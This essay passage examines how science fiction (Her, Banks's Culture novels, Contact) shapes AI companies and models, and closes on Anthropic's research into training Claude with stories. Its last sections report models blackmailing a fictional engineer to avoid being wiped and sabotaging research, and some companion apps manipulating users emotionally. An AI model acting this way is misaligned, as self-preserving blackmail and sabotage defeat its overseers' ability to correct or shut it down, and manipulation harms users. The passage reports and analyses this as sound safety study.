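Congress may eventually replace the patchwork of state laws. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). On 30 September its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, blocked the request, objecting that the bill might restrict free speech, including satire such as The Onion's (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

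The bill might not have settled the dispute over Sky anyway. The version senators introduced in 2025 covered computer-generated voices that are "readily identifiable" as a particular person's, which is close to the question Humphrey thought a jury would face.

### Whether *Her* is a warning

Blechman's joke applies to people who build something they took from a story. Altman fits this description better than Musk does because he said the film had inspired OpenAI. But the film inspired a way of using the technology rather than the technology itself. Apple had put a talking assistant, Siri, on its phones in 2011, before the film came out, and Jonze got part of his idea from talking to an early chatbot.

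It is much harder to decide whether the film is a warning against Samantha. TIME mentions people who see *Her* as a dystopia about the hollowness of loving a machine that can't experience love. Film Stories points to the crowd scenes, in which people walk past each other muttering into their earpieces. It also notes that neither Theodore nor the audience can know whether Samantha's affection is real or only programmed to please a customer.

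The film supports a sympathetic reading at least as well as a critical one. Samantha is good for Theodore in many ways, and the film doesn't mock him for loving her. She helps him through the worst part of his divorce, and by the end he may be ready for human company again. On the film's tenth anniversary, Wired called its clean and cosy future a modern fairy tale. If a cautionary tale is a story meant to show why something shouldn't be built, *Her* is a poor example, because it is sad mostly in the way that the end of any relationship is sad.

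Jonze mostly supported the sympathetic reading when the film came out. He told NPR (2013) that there was no simple answer to what it meant about technology, and that he was happy for some people to find it romantic and others sad, creepy or hopeful. He was blunter in a prickly interview with the BBC's *Newsnight*, quoted in Grantland's *Spike Jonze Would Like You to Know ‘Her’ Is NOT About Technology*, where he insisted that "it's not a movie about technology and society". Grantland reasonably found this a little naive, since a film can comment on its setting even if the director cares more about the love story.

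Spike Jonze, the director of *Her*, has since become worried about real chatbots. At a technology conference in 2026, he said it was awkward when people complimented him on Samantha's "incredible user interface", and that AIs "that pretend to be human are, you know, manipulative". He added that children need to grow up knowing that these convincing and seductive systems only recognise patterns. But he also said that, to him, today's chatbots resemble Samantha only on the surface, because he had wanted the audience to feel that she had a will of her own, according to Gizmodo's *Spike Jonze, Filmmaker Behind ‘Her,’ Warns of ‘Manipulative’ AI Chatbot Design*. He gave this warning after OpenAI had built its product, and it doesn't make the film itself a warning.

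If *Her* isn't clearly a warning, Altman can't simply have missed the warning. He did read the film selectively, adopting its interface but not its melancholy, and Newitz's Blueprint Problem, in which people treat a story as a plan for the future, describes this better than the Torment Nexus does. Jang worked with a film director on ChatGPT's personality, and they decided that it should gently turn down a user who asked it to be a girlfriend, whereas Samantha, the AI in *Her*, has a romance with her user. For matters of the heart, they suggested the reply "consider me a cheerleader, not a participant". This suggests that at least some people at OpenAI had seen the problem with the romance and tried to keep it out of ChatGPT.

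### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Leaving it out has proved difficult because many people go to chatbots for comfort, whatever the designers intended. In November, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported a study which found that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half have done so. These figures show a large demand for such help, but asking a chatbot for coping advice is very different from Theodore's attachment to Samantha.

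An experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025 came closer to testing the film's premise. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT by typing, by talking to a neutral voice or by talking to an engaging one. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises the results as showing that both the type of interaction and the subject of the conversations affected how emotionally dependent people became, and that those who trusted the chatbot more at the start tended to become more dependent. The heaviest users were also lonelier and spent less time with other people. However, participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

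Other evidence suggests that talk of addiction goes too far. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a 21-day trial with 183 participants, in which people found word games more habit-forming than daily chats with an AI companion. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that researchers have not shown these to be true attachment or a distinct addiction. The harm has appeared in some people, but nobody has shown that it is typical. Some cases are far worse than anything in *Her*. Gizmodo mentions a 14-year-old who killed himself moments after a Character.AI chatbot allegedly asked him to "come home".

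The closest match to the film's plot is what happened to GPT-4o, the model Altman introduced with the word "her". Critics later blamed it for flattering users and encouraging delusions, and some users grieved when OpenAI retired it. In the film, Theodore loses Samantha because she outgrows him, not because the company that sells her withdraws the product. *Her* includes very little about that company, or about what it might gain from keeping Theodore attached to Samantha. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six real companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation, such as making users feel guilty, when users tried to say goodbye.

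## Science fiction as a goal: Amodei's essay, the Culture novels and Claude's training

Dario Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) partly because people took his warnings about AI to mean he was a pessimist. The essay is about the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. He thinks it could defeat most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty and strengthen democracies against dictatorships, but not overnight, because experiments take time, data can be scarce, and laws and habits slow people down. He is more confident about medicine than about politics, and he has no clear answer to how people will earn a living once AI can do nearly all work.

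### A poem and a broken rule

Amodei took his title from "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", a poem Richard Brautigan wrote in January 1967 while he was poet in residence at the California Institute of Technology. The poem's speaker looks forward to a time when mammals and computers live together in harmony and people, freed from work, return to nature. Many readers have taken it as a sincere hippie daydream. Others think Brautigan was mocking that daydream, and the words "all watched over" support this reading because they can suggest unwelcome surveillance. Amodei's title leaves those words out. His only comment on the poem is a footnote linking to it, so it's hard to tell which reading he prefers.

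Near the start of the essay, Amodei says he wants to avoid "sci-fi" baggage. He thinks the few people who discuss radical AI futures often dwell on uploaded minds and space travel in a tone that makes the subject seem unreal. Without claiming that these technologies are impossible, he worries that the tone brings in unstated assumptions about which future is desirable and how society will work, so that the result reads like "a fantasy for a narrow subculture". Stross makes a similar complaint about technology billionaires.

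The rule is sensible, but Amodei breaks it. His list of ways to organise an economy that no longer needs human work includes "Whuffie points", a reputation-based currency from a novel by Cory Doctorow. He then closes the essay with Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games* (1988), and admits in a footnote that he is breaking his rule. He justifies this by saying there are few other places to find ambitious thought experiments about the future.

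### The Culture and its admirers

*The Player of Games* is one of ten books about the Culture, a rich society without money, run largely by superintelligent machines called Minds. Banks explained how it works in *A few notes on The Culture*, which he released online in 1994. About thirty trillion people live in the Culture, many of them on spaceships and huge artificial worlds. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, and human work has become something like a hobby. People can switch off pain, change sex and release drugs from their own glands. Banks also argued that a planned economy can be more productive than a market, and morally better, as long as ordinary citizens take a decisive part in the planning.

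Several of the richest men in technology love the Culture novels. Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", and Jeff Bezos called the series "a huge personal favorite" and tried to have Amazon adapt it for television, according to Deccan Herald's *Elon Musk is building a sci-fi world*. The Economist's *To understand the tech lords, look to their libraries* reports that *The Player of Games* was one of only two novels among the 23 books Zuckerberg recommended to his book club in 2015, and that DeepMind named a meeting room after Banks. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", according to *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026).

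The Economist suggests that the novels reassure people who worry about superintelligence and unemployment. In the Culture, robots have taken all the jobs and everyone is better off. Musk is the oddest of the admirers because, as Vice's *Why are Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reading utopian sci-fi* pointed out, the AI that runs the Culture looks a lot like the kind he had warned about.

Banks was a socialist. In a 2010 interview with Roberts (2014), he said he pretty much despised American libertarianism, and he described the Culture as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". But he also hoped that people might invent AIs that are "smarter and more decent than we are". So Banks and his admirers largely agree about machines but not about property. The Adam Smith Institute's *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* defends Musk and Bezos against the charge that they misread him. One possible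 defence is that someone can want the Culture's abundance and still believe that markets are the way to reach it.

Blechman's joke fits badly here because it requires the story to be a warning. Walter (2026) makes this point in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, although he thinks Musk misses something else in the novels. The Culture does have its dark places, as *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* in The New Atlantis puts it. In the first novel, *Consider Phlebas*, a man who has sided with the Culture's enemies tells one of its agents, "You're ruled by your machines." Banks told Roberts that he had bent over backwards in that book to present the opposing view. He also said he probably endorsed the Culture's point of view too much, and summed up his position as "La Culture: c'est moi".

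### The argument from *The Player of Games*

Amodei uses the novel to argue that the good future he describes is one towards which humanity already tends. His argument runs as follows:

1. A man from the Culture travels to a brutal empire that chooses its leaders through a game. The game is so complex that people's strategies reflect their political and philosophical outlook.
2. He beats the emperor, so the Culture's values win even in a contest designed by a society that believes in ruthless competition.
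3. They win because they are the sum of many small moral judgments that are hard to dispute. Most people agree that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, for example, and it is a short step from there to including everyone's children.
4. Followed to their conclusion, such judgments tend to produce democracy, the rule of law and the other ideals of the Enlightenment, though he allows that this may not be inevitable.
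5. AI offers a chance to get there faster.

The plot supports some of this. Jernau Gurgeh, the hero, wins by playing like a citizen of the Culture. But he is in the empire only because he was blackmailed. A drone, an intelligent robot, tempted him to cheat in a game at home, then used a recording of it to force him to accept a mission from Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service. When the emperor is about to lose the final game, he tries to shoot Gurgeh and dies when another drone deflects the shot. That drone then tells Gurgeh that the Culture sent him to bring down the empire and that he was a pawn in a much larger game. Gurgeh never learns that the two drones were the same machine in disguise.

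So the empire falls to deception and blackmail by machines as well as to better values. Gurgeh's victory also proves less than Amodei suggests, because Gurgeh is one of the Culture's best players and comes to attribute his success to long experience with games of every kind. And Banks, who shared the Culture's values, decided who would win. Amodei could fairly reply that the novel only illustrates his claim about moral judgments and that the claim would stand without it, but in that case the novel adds no evidence for the claim.

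The Culture also differs somewhat from the future Amodei describes. It has little that resembles the rule of law. Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) explains that someone who commits a serious enough crime gets a "slap drone", a robot minder, whether they want one or not. Vice notes that the Culture's AIs handle legislative decisions as well as everyday administration. Amodei wants AI to help make courts fairer, but says he isn't suggesting it should replace judges.

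### A ready-made justification

The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan call the Culture novels "ideological readymades", meaning prestigious stories that a leader can use when he needs to describe or justify a future. They don't think technology leaders are trying to turn the novels into fact. In their account, the industry expects AI to disrupt many people's working lives before it produces abundance, and the Culture novels make that abundance vivid enough to excuse the disruption.

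Boucher and McAvan also argue that the novels make rule by machines look normal. Minds govern the Culture, and Banks gave its humans a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Special Circumstances secretly does wrong to achieve good results, and they think this idea of a justified exception is central to Banks's appeal to the technology elite. They believe he treated much of this ironically and that his Silicon Valley admirers miss the irony.

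The point about justification fits Amodei reasonably well. He made his case before mentioning Banks, so the novel added colour and prestige rather than a plan. But Boucher and McAvan show only that executives praised the books, not that any of them used Special Circumstances to excuse a decision. They also misstate Amodei's argument. They say he thinks the Culture's values win because the Culture uses AI to cut short competition and violence, but he credited AI only with speeding up an existing tendency.

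Amodei also doesn't seem to want machines to run people's lives. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warned that people could end up "puppeted" by AI systems that watch them constantly and tell them what to do. He thought they might have good lives of a kind, but without freedom or pride in what they had done, which is close to what happens to Gurgeh.

Borrowing from Banks also has a good defence, which is that people who are asked to accept the risks of AI need some idea of what they would get in return. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* calls the existing answers "shockingly under-developed", though it praises Amodei's as among the most concrete. The students interviewed in Budapest could immediately name a film about a terrible future but struggled to describe a good future. Novelists have done much of the existing work of imagining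 good futures, and a reader can admire a novelist's imagined future without adopting the novelist's politics.

Banks's politics help explain why everyone shares the Culture's wealth, since the Culture has no money or private property. Anyone who adopts his vision without that feature needs another reason why the wealth would spread. Amodei hasn't settled on one. In 2024 he suggested a universal basic income, or an economy of AI systems that hand out resources to people, and said that all such solutions had many possible problems. By 2026 he was calling for progressive taxation and warning that some personal fortunes could reach trillions of dollars.

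### *Contact* and rebellious AI

*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's companion essay about risks, opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. A panel asks an astronomer who may represent humanity to an alien civilisation what single question she would put to the aliens. She would ask how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. At the end of the essay, Amodei imagines thousands of worlds facing the same test of survival.

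This is a modest use of fiction, because he takes a question from the film, not an answer. But it is in some tension with his complaint, a few paragraphs later, that some people who warned about AI in 2023 and 2024 put others off with language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. He even titles his section on AI systems that turn against people "I'm sorry, Dave", a line spoken by the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

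In that section, Amodei also suggests that science fiction could cause an AI to rebel. The text used to train language models includes many stories about AIs that rebel against humanity, and he says these could shape a model's expectations about its own behaviour. He presents this as one of several strange ways training could go wrong. Another is that a model might conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players.

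As a remedy, Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution, a document that describes the values and character it wants them to have. Amodei compares this to the way children form an identity by imitating the virtues of characters in books.

In Blechman's joke, a company misreads a warning. Amodei's scenario differs because the model learns from the bad example in the warning, even if nobody at the company has read the story.

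### Training Claude on new stories

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in May 2026, reports experiments that bear on this idea. It tries to explain a failure from the previous year, when researchers had put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI with access to a company's email learns that a man named Kyle is going to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe.

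The researchers considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally encouraged such behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training. For the Claude 4 models, nearly all of this training had consisted of ordinary chats, without cases in which the model used tools to act on its own. They hypothesise that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to continue all kinds of text. Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in that story to act. They write that it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction.

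One test of the hypothesis changed the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour to the character of Claude, and that the model lost some of that behaviour when it played another character. The test doesn't show where the other character's bad behaviour came from.

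Next, the researchers used a language model to write new stories about AIs that act as Claude's constitution asks. The stories, totaling 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words), were clearly fictional and did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios. They trained one model on the stories and then on general chats, and a second model on the chats alone. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in tests that tempted it to do wrong.

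In a separate experiment, which produced the best-known figure, Kutasov and colleagues cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on a large set of text that combined stories with documents about the constitution. The drop can't be attributed to the stories alone, because the documents directly discuss how Claude should behave.

Another comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of stories. Adding about 12,000 of them to the documents made misbehaviour 1.3 to 3 times rarer than using the documents alone. Many of the stories showed an AI staying calm in a difficult conversation and narrated its thoughts. The researchers don't know whether that content mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

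### What caused the blackmail

These experiments are good evidence that stories can change how a model behaves in situations that don't appear in the stories. They are much weaker evidence that old science fiction caused the blackmail, because new stories could improve the model's behavior whatever caused the problem.

Training without any stories worked too. Kutasov and colleagues tried 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of training on scenarios like the tests, which had brought Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour down from 22% to about 1%. The improvement doesn't show that Claude had blackmailed people because it had read too little advice.

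To test the cause directly, researchers would have to remove the stories about rebellious AI from the pretraining text, train a model on the rest and see whether it still resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* includes no such experiment. The behaviour might also have come from nonfiction about the dangers of AI, or from thrillers and news reports in which people under threat use what they know about their enemies. In the blackmail example the researchers print, the model reasons that it can't pursue its assigned goal once it has been shut down, which resembles Bostrom's argument at least as much as it does a film.

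The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) presents a probable contributor as the cause, although the article itself quotes the researchers' "most likely". Anthropic had encouraged this by blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a statement the article also quotes. That claim is firmer than the researchers' technical account, which attributes the behavior mostly to the gap in safety training. But "internet text" includes years of nonfiction about AI risk, so the headline made Anthropic's claim narrower as well as more dramatic.
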